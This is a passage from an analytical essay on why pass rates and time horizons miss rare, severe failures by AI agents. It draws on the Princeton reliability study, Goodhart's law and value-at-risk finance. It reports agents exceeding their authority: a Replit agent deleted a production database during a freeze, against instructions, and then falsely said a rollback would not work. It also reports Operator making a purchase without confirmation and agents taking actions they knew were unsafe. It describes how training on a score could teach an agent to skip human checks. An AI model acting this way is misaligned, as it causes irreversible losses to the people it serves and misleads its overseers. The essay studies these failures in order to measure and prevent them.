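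Ord noticed from the start that people didn't fit the constant-hazard pattern. Human testers had a success rate of about 50 percent at 1.5 hours and were still above 20 percent at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of about 0.4 percent. Ord miscalculated this as 6.25 percent, so the discrepancy is larger than he thought.

Hamilton (2026) then tested whether the chance of failure stays constant for AI agents. He used the Weibull distribution, a standard model in survival analysis, which has the form

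p(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

When k = 1, this is Ord's model, in which the risk of failure per minute is constant. When k is below 1, that risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model he tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant rate because of this result.

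Hamilton reads the decline as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. Ord had already pointed out in the original paper that if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the average failure rate will appear to decline even if each task's own rate is constant, because the tasks that agents fail early are mostly the hard ones. The fitted curve is consistent with both explanations.

For very short tasks, the choice of curve matters enormously. The next table gives the horizons of an agent with a 50 percent horizon of exactly one hour, using β = 1 for METR's curve and k = 0.6 for the Weibull:

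| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 4 seconds | less than a tenth of a second |

Ord reports that, with the fitted values, the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is 1/20 of the one from METR's curve. Hamilton compared the two curves on 14 language models and found that each fitted better on seven, so the data don't show which is right. He estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell them apart at failure rates around 0.01 percent.

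Extending METR's fitted curve to 99 percent reliability gives strange results. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50 percent horizon of one hour, would have a 99 percent horizon below one minute. The model's published horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent imply about 38 seconds at 99 percent. For Opus 4.6, the published figures of 12 hours and 70 minutes imply about 19 seconds. The newer model would be able to do tasks twelve times as long at 50 percent reliability, but only half as long at 99 percent. This is good evidence against using the fitted curve to estimate a 99 percent horizon, but poor evidence that reliability on short tasks got worse, because METR measured the two models on different suites and a few failures on easy tasks can flatten the curve.

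### What it would take to measure 99 percent

METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Its whole suite has fewer than 300 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, though the best models' 50 percent horizons were in that range at the time.

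Three hundred tasks is probably not too many. An agent that fails 1 percent of tasks would fail three of the 300 on average, but it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing none. Repeating a smaller set of tasks wouldn't help much, because the set might not include the kind of task the agent fails.

The tasks would also need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and human times for them harder to measure. The answer keys would have to be much better than 99 percent correct. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98 percent, and METR would have to estimate every model's 99 percent horizon as zero. A true limit on reliability would have a similar effect. One of the curves that METR tried caps the success rate at 99.5 percent, on the grounds that people fail about one in every 100 to 200 trivial tasks. An agent with that cap has no 99.9 percent horizon,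 however short the task.

Marcus responded to METR's result for Mythos in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objecting that a graph based on 50 percent success doesn't address reliability at all. He argued that nobody had data at 95 or 99 percent, and that even a model that had exhausted METR's tasks at the 50 percent level had plenty of room to improve at 80 percent. In a general answer to questions about higher success rates, not addressed to Marcus, METR concedes that the data are lacking. It expects time horizons at those rates to follow a similar trend, because the horizons at 50 and 80 percent have done so, doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively in the original data.

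This answer is reasonable about the direction of progress, but the close agreement between the two trends makes it look stronger than it is. Both figures come from the same curve for each model, so the 80 percent trend isn't an independent check on the 50 percent trend. Similar growth rates also keep the ratio between the two horizons about the same. With a doubling time of seven months, Ord's constant-hazard model put the 99 percent horizon about four years behind the 50 percent horizon. The Bayesian reanalysis estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, which would shorten the delay to a little over two years. However, Hamilton's results suggest the constant-hazard ratio is too optimistic.

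Marcus also objected that the graph covers only software tasks, and evidence from real work supports some caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. Success rates ranged by kind of work from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on such work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. OpenAI's results don't directly test METR's measurements, because the two sets of tasks were chosen, timed and scored differently, but an operator still can't assume that a horizon from one set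 of tasks will hold on another.

### The remaining 1 percent

Even if METR had thousands of sound, varied tasks and could measure a 99 percent horizon exactly, the calculation would still use only each task's length and whether each run passed. Like the pass rate, a horizon at any success rate therefore can't distinguish a catastrophic failure from a harmless one.

Ranking the refund agents by horizon would also put them in the wrong order. With a threshold of 96 percent, which lies between their pass rates, refunds are within B's horizon but beyond A's.

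Failures could become more severe as horizons lengthen. METR warns that an agent which needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and that each intervention will then take more work. If an agent has a 99 percent horizon of eight hours, its operator can expect about one failure in every hundred eight-hour tasks. Time horizons don't measure whether that failure wastes an afternoon's work or destroys the company's only copy of its records.

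## Severe failures by agents that scored well

An operator could safely choose agents by pass rate if the agents that failed less often also did less damage when they failed. The losses in the refund example are invented, so they can't be used to tell whether that is usually true.

Few tests of real agents can show whether agents that score well still fail severely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classified 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour, of which 34 keep the agent in a sandbox, where it can't touch real systems, and 28 score runs by fixed rules. Benchmarks that give severe failures more weight than mild ones are rare. The Princeton study of agent reliability is one of the few sources that rate both how often agents break rules and how badly.

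### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model as an agent on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that most people can answer but that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In the second, the airline part of τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and pays refunds for simulated customers.

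The team used 26 of the airline tasks and left out the 24 faulty ones. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, some of the faulty tasks had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, so an agent that followed the policy failed and one that broke it could pass.

The study's protocol calls for five runs of each task under identical conditions. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, changed the data format, or interrupted a fifth of the agent's calls with faults such as time-outs. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off the random sampling of words, so the agents may be less consistent at ordinary settings.

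The team calculated twelve metrics from these runs, grouped under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. Accuracy (the pass rate) rose steadily from older models to newer ones, but the overall reliability score rose much less, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

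Results varied across the individual metrics. Most models handled technical faults well, but some did much worse when a request was reworded. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Newer models estimated their average success rate more accurately, but were not always better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

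The slow rise in reliability is not evidence about severe failures, because the overall score excludes safety and none of its components depends on how much harm a run did. Evidence about harm has to come from the separate safety metrics. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, has an overall reliability of 0.70 on the airline tasks even though it broke at least one rule in 64 percent of its runs. Its robustness score is 0.98 because that metric compares success with and without disturbances, and the model seldom succeeded in either case.

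### How often the models broke rules, and how badly

To assess safety, the team checked the airline runs for violations such as wrong charges, changes the customer hadn't requested, and skipped identity checks. The following figures come from Princeton's results pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The severity column is the average weight of the runs with a violation, on the study's scale of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high.

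| Model | Accuracy | Runs with a violation | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 64.1% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 5.1% | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 6.4% | 0.60 |

The violation rates and average severities give a range for the number of high-severity runs. The rates for all three models fit 78 runs, or three per task instead of the five in the protocol. GPT-5.5 therefore had a violation in 5 runs, and its average severity of 0.60 means that their weights add up to 3. Five weights can add up to 3 only if one is high and four are medium, or if two are high, one is medium and two are low. So GPT-5.5 had one or two high-severity runs out of 78. The same calculation gives one or two for GPT-5.2 and between 20 and 30 for Claude 3 Haiku.

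Between the oldest model and GPT-5.5, high-severity runs fell at least tenfold while accuracy almost quadrupled. This is evidence that scores and safety can improve together.

The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is less reassuring. Failed runs fell from 31 to 16, but runs with a violation rose from 4 to 5, and each model had one or two high-severity runs. These counts are far too small to show that GPT-5.5 got worse, or to rule out that it got somewhat better. They do show that a buyer may learn little about severe failures from a large gain in accuracy.

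In Princeton's published figures for all 15 models, combined over both benchmarks, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.83 with the share of runs free of violations. Its correlation with the harm score, which is higher when violations are milder, is only about 0.28. More accurate models broke rules less often, but their violations weren't much milder.

Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an earlier round of results in which the second most accurate of 13 agents passed 80.8 percent of its runs and broke a rule in only about 3 percent. Its violations had an average severity of 0.75, the highest in the table, although with so few violations the average could easily have been different.

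The harm an agent does also depends heavily on what it has permission to do. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a safety score of 1.00 on GAIA, where it looks up answers, and 0.92 on the airline tasks, where it can charge customers and cancel their flights. A score of 1 means no measured harm. Averaging the two scores makes the model look safer than it is on tasks that involve money.

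### A language model as the judge

These violation figures all depend on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that the team used as a judge. It read the record of each run, checked for violations of a list of rules, and rated errors from 0 to 10. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because the possible harms are too varied for fixed rules, but they list it among the study's limitations and want to add human checks.

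The severity labels in the results don't match those given to the judge. The team told GPT-4o, the judge, that ratings of 3.5 to 5.5 were medium, 6 to 8 were high and appropriate for exposed personal data, and 8.5 to 10 were critical and appropriate for destroyed data. When the team calculated the harm score, however, it counted ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 as low, those above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, and only those above 8 as high. A leak of personal data that the judge rated 7 is therefore "high" on the judge's scale but "medium" in the results.

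By that rule, the one or two worst runs of GPT-5.5 had ratings in the range that the instructions reserved for destroyed data and compromised systems. A mistake with a simulated airline booking hardly seems to deserve such a rating. The published scores don't show whether GPT-4o rated the runs too severely or found something that would have been serious with a real customer.

GPT-4o may also have misapplied the airline's rules. When Yao and colleagues tested it as an agent on τ-bench, it failed more than a third of its retail runs, so it doesn't always handle this kind of policy well. Judging a finished run is probably easier than carrying out the task, but even one mistake could change the comparison. If one of GPT-5.5's five violations was a false alarm, its true violation rate was 5.1 percent, the same as GPT-5.2's.

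In *New Paper*, an essay about the earlier version with 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan called their findings tentative and wrote that they were still working on how to measure safety. The broad decline in violations since 2024 is large enough to hold even if the judge made many errors, but such errors could account for the small differences between recent models.

### The deletion of a production database

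No run in the airline tests could do lasting damage, because the customers and bookings weren't real. But in July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted an app's production database, the live database that the app depends on. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out the agent by building the app with it and describing his progress in public.

By Lemkin's account, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data with a rollback. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production databases.

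If Lemkin had given the agent 500 instructions and deleting the database had been its only failure, its pass rate would have been 99.8 percent, the same as if the only failure had been a button in the wrong colour. A scorer that checked the database just after the deletion would have failed the run, but one that checked only after Lemkin had restored it would have found every record in place.

The size of the loss depended largely on things outside the agent. Because the rollback worked, Lemkin lost time and some confidence in the product. Without a usable backup, the same command would have been a catastrophic failure. The loss could also have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement about the rollback. A test that records only the agent's action cannot distinguish these outcomes.

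The incident fits a pattern in controlled tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that, in several independent benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. Adding safety instructions to the prompt usually reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 percent. The survey took these findings from the benchmarks' own reports and did not check them. If they are right, telling an agent not to touch a database protects it only weakly, and Replit's decision to separate the databases addressed the more important problem.

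Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have exposed the weakness before release. They suggest that analyzing error severity would have revealed destructive actions, and that rewording the instructions would have shown whether the ban on deletion held. This is plausible if the agent deleted data fairly often in such situations. But a severity score includes a deletion only if one happens during the test, and their measure for reworded instructions is a ratio of success rates, which one deletion in thousands of runs would hardly change.

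They also say that developers had internally assessed the agents in such incidents as capable. That is weaker evidence than a published score on comparable work, and it does not show how well Replit's agent would have done on a good benchmark in July 2025.

### Accidents without a known rate

A similar mistake caused a smaller loss in 2025. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking for confirmation as it should have. Replit's agent also acted without permission, but it could erase a company's records, which is more harmful than spending a little money.

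A chatbot that only gives advice can also cause a loss. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could travel to a family funeral and claim a discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. The harm was small and could be compensated with money.

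Reports like these show that severe failures can happen, but not how often. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and airlines know how many hours they fly. Nobody publishes a comparable count of the sessions in which agents could have deleted a production database. A news story about one deletion would read the same whether the rate was one in 100,000 such sessions, which would be alarming, or one in 100 million, which might be better than human administrators manage. The number of accidents is also uncertain, because many companies would rather not publicise theirs.

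A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate in particular conditions. Suppose an agent deletes data only when it has access to a live database during a freeze, and does so in 5 percent of those sessions. If these are one in 1,000 of all sessions, the agent deletes data once in 20,000 sessions overall. But a developer who always works in those conditions has a 1 in 20 chance of losing data in each session, and after 14 sessions is more likely than not to have lost some. Lia and Dipta saw a similar effect on ordinary failures when they added hazards to existing tasks.

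Tests can deliberately create the dangerous conditions. In 122 runs in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions, spread across 10 of the runs (about 8 percent). Because the institute carried out these runs under special conditions, the 8 percent does not estimate how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use, but it does show that the behaviour was not rare under those conditions.

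The institute's figures also illustrate a weakness in counting runs. Ten runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions, so at least one run had more than one. A scorer that marks each run as a pass or a fail would record ten failures no matter how many times the agent overstepped in each. Neither the number of runs nor the number of actions measures how much damage the actions would have done outside a test.

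### Fewer violations and wider use

The trend in the Princeton data is the best evidence against worrying about these failures. The most capable model from each company followed the rules most often, and violations have fallen too far since the oldest models for chance in a few runs to explain the drop. On these tasks, rising pass rates since 2024 have therefore been some indication of safety. If the trend continues, choosing the agent with the highest score may remain a reasonable rule of thumb.

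In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues consider a stronger version of this optimism, in which agents become so accurate that the nature of their remaining failures no longer matters. They say high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Even 99.999 percent might not be enough for the retailer with 10,000 refund requests a day. It would still average one failure every ten days, and any of those failures could be a million-dollar payment.

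A falling rate can also go together with rising total harm. The expected total is

number of runs × chance of a harmful failure per run × average loss when one happens

and better scores tend to increase the first and last of these quantities, because operators give more work and wider permissions to an agent they trust. On the study's own scale, GPT-5.5 caused about one twelfth as much weighted harm per run as Claude 3 Haiku. If companies used it for twelve times as many runs, the total would be back where it started. The scale stops at 1.0, so it also leaves out any increase in what the worst mistakes cost.

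If a new version of refund agent B made each kind of failure one tenth as often, its pass rate would be 99.7 percent and it would make a ruinous payment once in 100,000 requests. Impressed by this, the retailer might send it 100,000 requests a day instead of 10,000 and raise the largest amount it can pay out from 1 million to 5 million dollars. The agent would still make about one ruinous payment a day on average, but each one could cost five times as much.

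The Princeton study was not designed to show whether this is happening with real agents, which depends on their usage and permissions. More total harm would not by itself be a reason to stop using agents. An agent that handles ten times as many refunds also saves ten times as much work, and the staff it replaces would have made some bad payments too. A fair comparison needs the loss per refund for both the agent and the staff, including rare large payments.

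## How optimising a metric can enlarge the failures it ignores

The pass rate also influences what companies build. Developers train agents to raise it and keep the scaffold changes that help, and buyers pick the agent with the highest score. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the average success rate is a "clean optimization target".

Optimising a metric that ignores catastrophic failures can leave those failures unchanged. For example, correcting a confusing tool description may raise an agent's pass rate without affecting how often catastrophic failures happen or how much harm they do. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from a milder concern of this kind, that training for good average performance can fail to control the probability of rare, very harmful events. A stronger claim is that optimising the metric makes those events worse,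 so the agent would have been safer if nobody had tried to improve its score.

### From agent A to agent B

The stronger claim rests on three premises:

1. The metric does not get worse when the losses in the tail grow.
2. Some available change to the agent improves the metric and makes the tail worse.
3. Training or selection finds that change and keeps it.

If all three premises are true, the score rises while the worst failures become more common or more expensive. The first is true of the pass rate, pass^k and the time horizon. It is also true of the 99th percentile loss when the growing losses lie above that percentile. The second and third are empirical, and either can be false for a particular agent. For example, if the retailer's payment system rejects every refund above 500 dollars, no change to the agent can produce a million-dollar payment.

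A developer turns refund agent A into agent B by deleting one instruction, which tells it to ask a person about unusual payments. The 500 tasks that stalled for lack of a reply no longer stall, but the agent now makes 300 mistakes that a person would have caught, including the million-dollar payment. The pass rate rises by two percentage points. It would still rise if agent B's failures in 10,000 tasks were 499 million-dollar payments, because agent A failed 500 tasks.

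Training can have the same result without any developer deciding to remove the check. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 requests involve unusual payments and that all the failures occur among them. Each pass earns a reward of 1, while a task left unfinished and a million-dollar mistake both earn 0. Asking for confirmation on these requests then earns 0.50 on average and going ahead earns 0.70, so the agent learns to stop asking.

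Rewarding the agent by dollars saved wouldn't necessarily help, because training, like testing, can include too few attempts to reveal a rare failure. On these unusual requests, asking costs an average of 5 dollars and going ahead costs an average of about 1,003 dollars. But if the agent practises going ahead only 200 times, there is an 82 percent chance that it never makes the large payment. Its average loss then appears to be about 3 dollars, so training again favours going ahead.

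Choosing between agents can also enlarge the failures a metric ignores, even without training. Suppose the retailer approves any agent with a pass rate of at least 95 percent and a 99th percentile loss of at most 10 dollars, then buys the one with the highest pass rate. Both agents qualify, and the retailer buys B. The percentile limit offers little protection, because an agent with B's pass rate could make 100 payments of a million dollars each in a day, lose over 100 million dollars, and still qualify.

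### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law today is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a metric and its goal.

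In the regressional kind, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. If 50 agents all have a true pass rate of 95 percent and a buyer tests each on 1,000 runs, the highest score will be about 96.5 percent by chance. The buyer will get a lower pass rate than the test suggested, but the chosen agent is no worse than the others. More runs would reduce this effect, but they would only make B more certain to beat A.

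The extremal kind occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Something similar could happen to a refund agent. Developers might first raise its pass rate from 60 to 90 percent by teaching it to read account records correctly, which prevents mistakes of every size. Once most of the remaining failures are unanswered requests for confirmation, the easiest way to raise the rate further is to make the agent stop asking. A buyer who saw safety improve with pass rate in the weaker versions would then wrongly expect the new version to be safer.

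Causal Goodhart effects occur when an intervention changes how the metric and the goal are connected. For example, a teacher who alters test scores makes them useless as a guide to what the pupils know. The refund example fits best here, because deleting A's confirmation step is also an intervention. It is more harmful than altering the scores, which doesn't change what the pupils know. The confirmation step limits both the pass rate and the losses, so deleting it raises both.

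The adversarial kind involves someone with different aims, such as a vendor paid by pass rate who deletes the confirmation step knowing what it prevents. An AI system could also manipulate its own score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treated this as plausible for later systems but left it out of its experiments because the models were too weak to do it. Optimising a metric can enlarge the failures it ignores even when no one has bad intentions.

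How much damage optimisation does can depend on the tail of the gap between metric and goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple model

M = G + ξ

where M is the metric, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. When ξ is normally distributed, the effect is very weak. When ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than G, M and G become negatively correlated among the highest values of M. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, this has a simple explanation. A fairly high score is still some evidence of quality, whereas an enormous score almost certainly comes from an enormous discrepancy, so the expected quality falls back towards the average.

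That result fits the refund agents only loosely. Their hidden losses have a very long tail, but a larger hidden loss doesn't raise the pass rate the way a larger ξ raises M. Also, in the independent case, extreme selection at worst returns expected quality to average, whereas A's owner ends up far worse off than at the start.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) summarises a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who formalised the idea that leaving some of our preferences out of a system's objective can be catastrophic when the system makes the best possible use of resources for that objective. In the refund example, the resource is the time requests spend waiting for a person to check them. The pass rate rewards completed refunds and gives no credit for preventing a huge loss, so an optimiser will take time away from the check and use it to complete refunds.

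### An investor with a value-at-risk limit

Banks faced this problem after they began, in the 1990s, to use value at risk, or percentile loss, to limit their risks as well as describe them. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out mathematically how a rational investor would respond to such a limit.

Their investor starts with wealth W₀ and chooses how much to have at the end of a period in each possible state of the economy. Money in a crash costs more to secure in advance than money in a boom of the same probability. If ξ now stands for this price per unit of probability and W for final wealth, the investor solves

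maximise E[u(W)] subject to E[ξW] ≤ W₀ and P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

where u is the investor's utility, which rises ever more slowly with wealth. The first condition is the budget. The second is the value-at-risk limit, which allows wealth to end below a floor F with a probability of at most α.

Without the limit, the investor holds less wealth in states where wealth is more expensive. To meet the limit, the investor must hold at least the floor in all but a set of states with total probability at most α. The worst states are the most expensive to cover, because the price is highest there and the gap to the floor is largest. So the investor covers the moderately bad states and leaves out the worst ones, which have a total probability of exactly α. The choice of which states to leave out doesn't depend on the investor's wealth or taste for risk.

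This explains why the worst states remain uninsured. Losses in those states grow because the investor has a fixed budget and pays for insurance in the moderate states by holding less wealth in all the others, both the good and the worst.

Basak and Shapiro's graphs use a starting wealth of one dollar, a floor of 90 cents, an α of 1 percent, a one-year period and logarithmic utility. Their formulas then give these final amounts:

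| State of the economy | Probability | Wealth without the limit | Wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 62% | above 1.01 dollars | above 0.90 dollars |
| Moderately bad | 37% | 0.45 to 1.01 dollars | 0.90 dollars |
| Worst | 1% | below 0.45 dollars | below 0.40 dollars |

The limit reduces the 99th percentile loss from 55 cents to 10 cents, but in the worst 1 percent of cases the investor now loses at least 60 cents instead of at least 55.

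The investor may also take bigger risks before the end of the period. When the economy is near the border between the moderate and the worst states, a small change can determine whether the investor must finish with 90 cents or can accept 40. Basak and Shapiro show that the investor then puts a larger share of wealth into stocks than someone without a limit would, hoping for a recovery that brings wealth back to the floor.

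In the paper's calculations, losses in the worst states were only 1 to 10 percent larger than those of an investor with no limit. The paper's larger figure, losses that are often two to ten times as large, comes from a comparison with an investor who must limit expected losses instead. That investor partly insures the worst states and so loses less in them than an investor with no limit. For very cautious investors over short periods, even this difference almost vanishes.

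The result also depends on how prices move. In Basak and Shapiro's model, prices change smoothly. When Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) allowed sudden jumps, the investor moved towards insuring all the bad states, which eased the problem. A percentile limit can therefore make the worst losses larger, but it may not always do so.

A company deploying agents can face the same incentive. Suppose that in every 10,000 refunds, 150 would lose 100 dollars each and 50 would lose a million dollars each unless someone checked them. Checking a small refund takes a minute, and checking a large one takes an hour. The company's 99th percentile limit allows only 100 losses above 10 dollars. If staff check all the large refunds and none of the small ones, the company loses 15,000 dollars but breaks the limit, because it has 150 such losses. The quickest way to comply is to check 100 small refunds and no large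 ones, which takes 100 minutes and loses just over 50 million dollars.

The increase here is far greater than 10 percent because the company cares only about complying cheaply. Basak and Shapiro's investor still dislikes large losses, which restrains its choice of portfolio even beyond the percentile. An agent trained only on its pass rate has no similar restraint unless its developers add one.

### Trading options to lower the reported risk

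Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, considered a bank that deliberately trades options to lower its value at risk, unlike Basak and Shapiro's investor, who does not want to get around the limit. The bank buys protection against losses just beyond the figure it wants to report, and sells others protection against losses just beyond its current figure.

Suppose the bank's 99th percentile loss is 100 million dollars and it wants to report 60 million. It buys an option that pays back any part of its loss above 60 million. To cover the cost, it sells three options, each of which requires it to pay out any part of that same loss above 100 million. Ignoring the options' prices, a loss of 90 million becomes 60 million, a loss of 150 million becomes 210 million, and a loss of 200 million becomes 360 million. Daníelsson has the bank sell a call, but the effect he describes requires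 puts, and the bank must sell more of them than it buys.

The bank's 99th percentile loss is now 60 million, as it reported, and Daníelsson notes that the bank acted within its rights. But it has moved losses from a part of the distribution that the regulator measures to a part that the regulator doesn't. By his account, the trade makes the bank riskier and also lowers its expected profit. He argues that a measure such as expected shortfall would rule out this manoeuvre.

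Value-at-risk limits can also make losses worse when many firms share them. Daníelsson describes how prices became more volatile during the Russian crisis of 1998, pushing many institutions over their limits at about the same time. They sold similar assets together, which drove prices down further. His corollary to Goodhart's law is that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." In Basak and Shapiro's model, investors with such limits also make a falling market more volatile.

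The 1998 crisis is weaker evidence about the limits themselves, because banks had other reasons to sell. Daníelsson acknowledges that many investors worsened the 1987 market crash by following the same trading strategy, although regulation played no direct role. This mechanism also works through shared prices, and refund agents in separate companies usually have no similar connection.

### A symptom detector that found no cases

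An experiment at Massachusetts General Hospital shows how an AI system can score well while failing completely on rare cases. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that repeatedly revise their own behaviour. The team's program, Pythia, rewrites a language model's instructions to improve its detection of symptoms in medical text. The team tested it on shortness of breath (present in 23 percent of cases), chest pain (12 percent) and brain fog from long COVID (3 percent).

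The share of true cases that the system found swung between 100 percent and zero from one revision to the next, and the swings were worse for rarer symptoms. For brain fog, the system was at one point 95 percent accurate while detecting no cases. A program that always answered "no" would have been 97 percent accurate. If 3 percent of the test cases had brain fog, the system must also have raised false alarms in about 2 percent of cases.

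Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) attributes the collapse to the pursuit of a better score. By its account, the system could improve its score by becoming more conservative, and each revision made it more so until it detected nothing. This would fit the three premises closely, with the missed cases in place of the tail. But the explanation doesn't identify the score being optimised, and the wild swings suggest that part of the problem was an unstable process that overshot in both directions.

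Their attempts to fix the problem support both explanations. They first added a second AI system to monitor and correct the process, and the swings got worse. They then let the process finish and had a "selector agent" choose the best version from all the revisions. This prevented the collapse, and the chosen version beat expert-compiled word lists by 331 percent on brain fog and 7 percent on chest pain.

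Choosing the highest scorer favours agent B over A when the score is a pass rate, but it succeeded here, probably because the researchers used a different score. They mention wanting criteria that go beyond the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found. F1 is zero for any detector that finds nothing, so if they did select on F1, choosing the highest scorer would have protected the rare cases.

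The experiment is limited as evidence about agents because Pythia's detector labels text and takes no actions. Every missed case also counts the same, so the study addresses how rare failures are but not how severe. It is more relevant to monitors that watch agents. A monitor that never raised an alarm about agent B's payments would be 99.99 percent accurate at spotting million-dollar mistakes. A developer who selected monitors by accuracy might well choose it over one that caught every such mistake but raised a false alarm on one payment in a thousand.

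To test the argument directly, researchers would optimise one agent for task success and count its severe failures before and after. Neither the experiment above nor the comparison of 15 models by Rabanser and colleagues does that. Those 15 models differ in size, developer and training method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of optimising for a higher pass rate.

### When mild and severe failures share causes

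The finance and refund-agent examples both depend on someone being able to improve the metric by making rare, severe failures more likely or more damaging. Often the easier way to improve the metric also reduces those failures. An agent that misplaces a decimal point may turn a 10-dollar refund into 100 dollars, or a 100,000-dollar refund into a million. Training it to read amounts correctly prevents both mistakes, even if the training reward penalises them equally.

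When this is the usual pattern, a tail-blind metric is a good target. If training halves every kind of failure that agent B makes, its pass rate rises to 98.5 percent and the retailer makes a ruinous payment every two days on average instead of every day. The lower violation rates of capable models fit this account well. Under this account, harmful changes exist, but training finds the helpful ones first, or more often.

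Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case that supports this objection but may also show its limits. Pupils' results on two school tests are correlated, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains that general skill, scores on both tests may rise. But the remaining differences between pupils then come mostly from other causes, so a pupil's score on one test predicts their score on the other less well. Similarly, if all refund agents read accounts better, they could all become safer, but the choice between them might then depend on something else, such as how often they ask for confirmation.

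A single product update can also make both kinds of change. If the developers halve B's failures but leave out the confirmation step, its average loss is still about 50 dollars per task, a hundred times A's. A buyer who compares it only with the earlier B will see every figure improve. Comparing it with an agent that received the same training and kept the check would show the effect of leaving the check out.

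A tester can tell these cases apart by giving the agent the same tasks and permissions before and after optimisation, then comparing the number of severe failures per run and the damage they do. If ordinary and severe failures mostly share causes, severe failures become rarer as the pass rate rises, and no more damaging on average. If the optimisation has raised the pass rate by increasing the risk from severe failures, they become more frequent or more damaging.

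Severe failures have to be counted per run, not per failure. Suppose an agent goes from 500 failures in 10,000 runs, 5 of them severe, to 100 failures in the same number of runs, 3 of them severe. The agent is safer because it has fewer severe failures, but their share of all failures has tripled from 1% to 3%. A measure of average severity among failures would therefore wrongly show the agent getting worse.

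Even when a tester counts very rare failures directly, it takes many runs to detect a change in their rate. If optimisation doubled the rate of million-dollar payments from 1 in 20,000 runs to 1 in 10,000, a tester would need roughly 450,000 runs of each version to detect the increase reliably. Changes in the behaviour that leads to such payments are much easier to detect. If the agent used to ask for confirmation on half of all unusual payments and now asks on 30 percent, about 100 unusual payments with each version would usually be enough to reveal the change.

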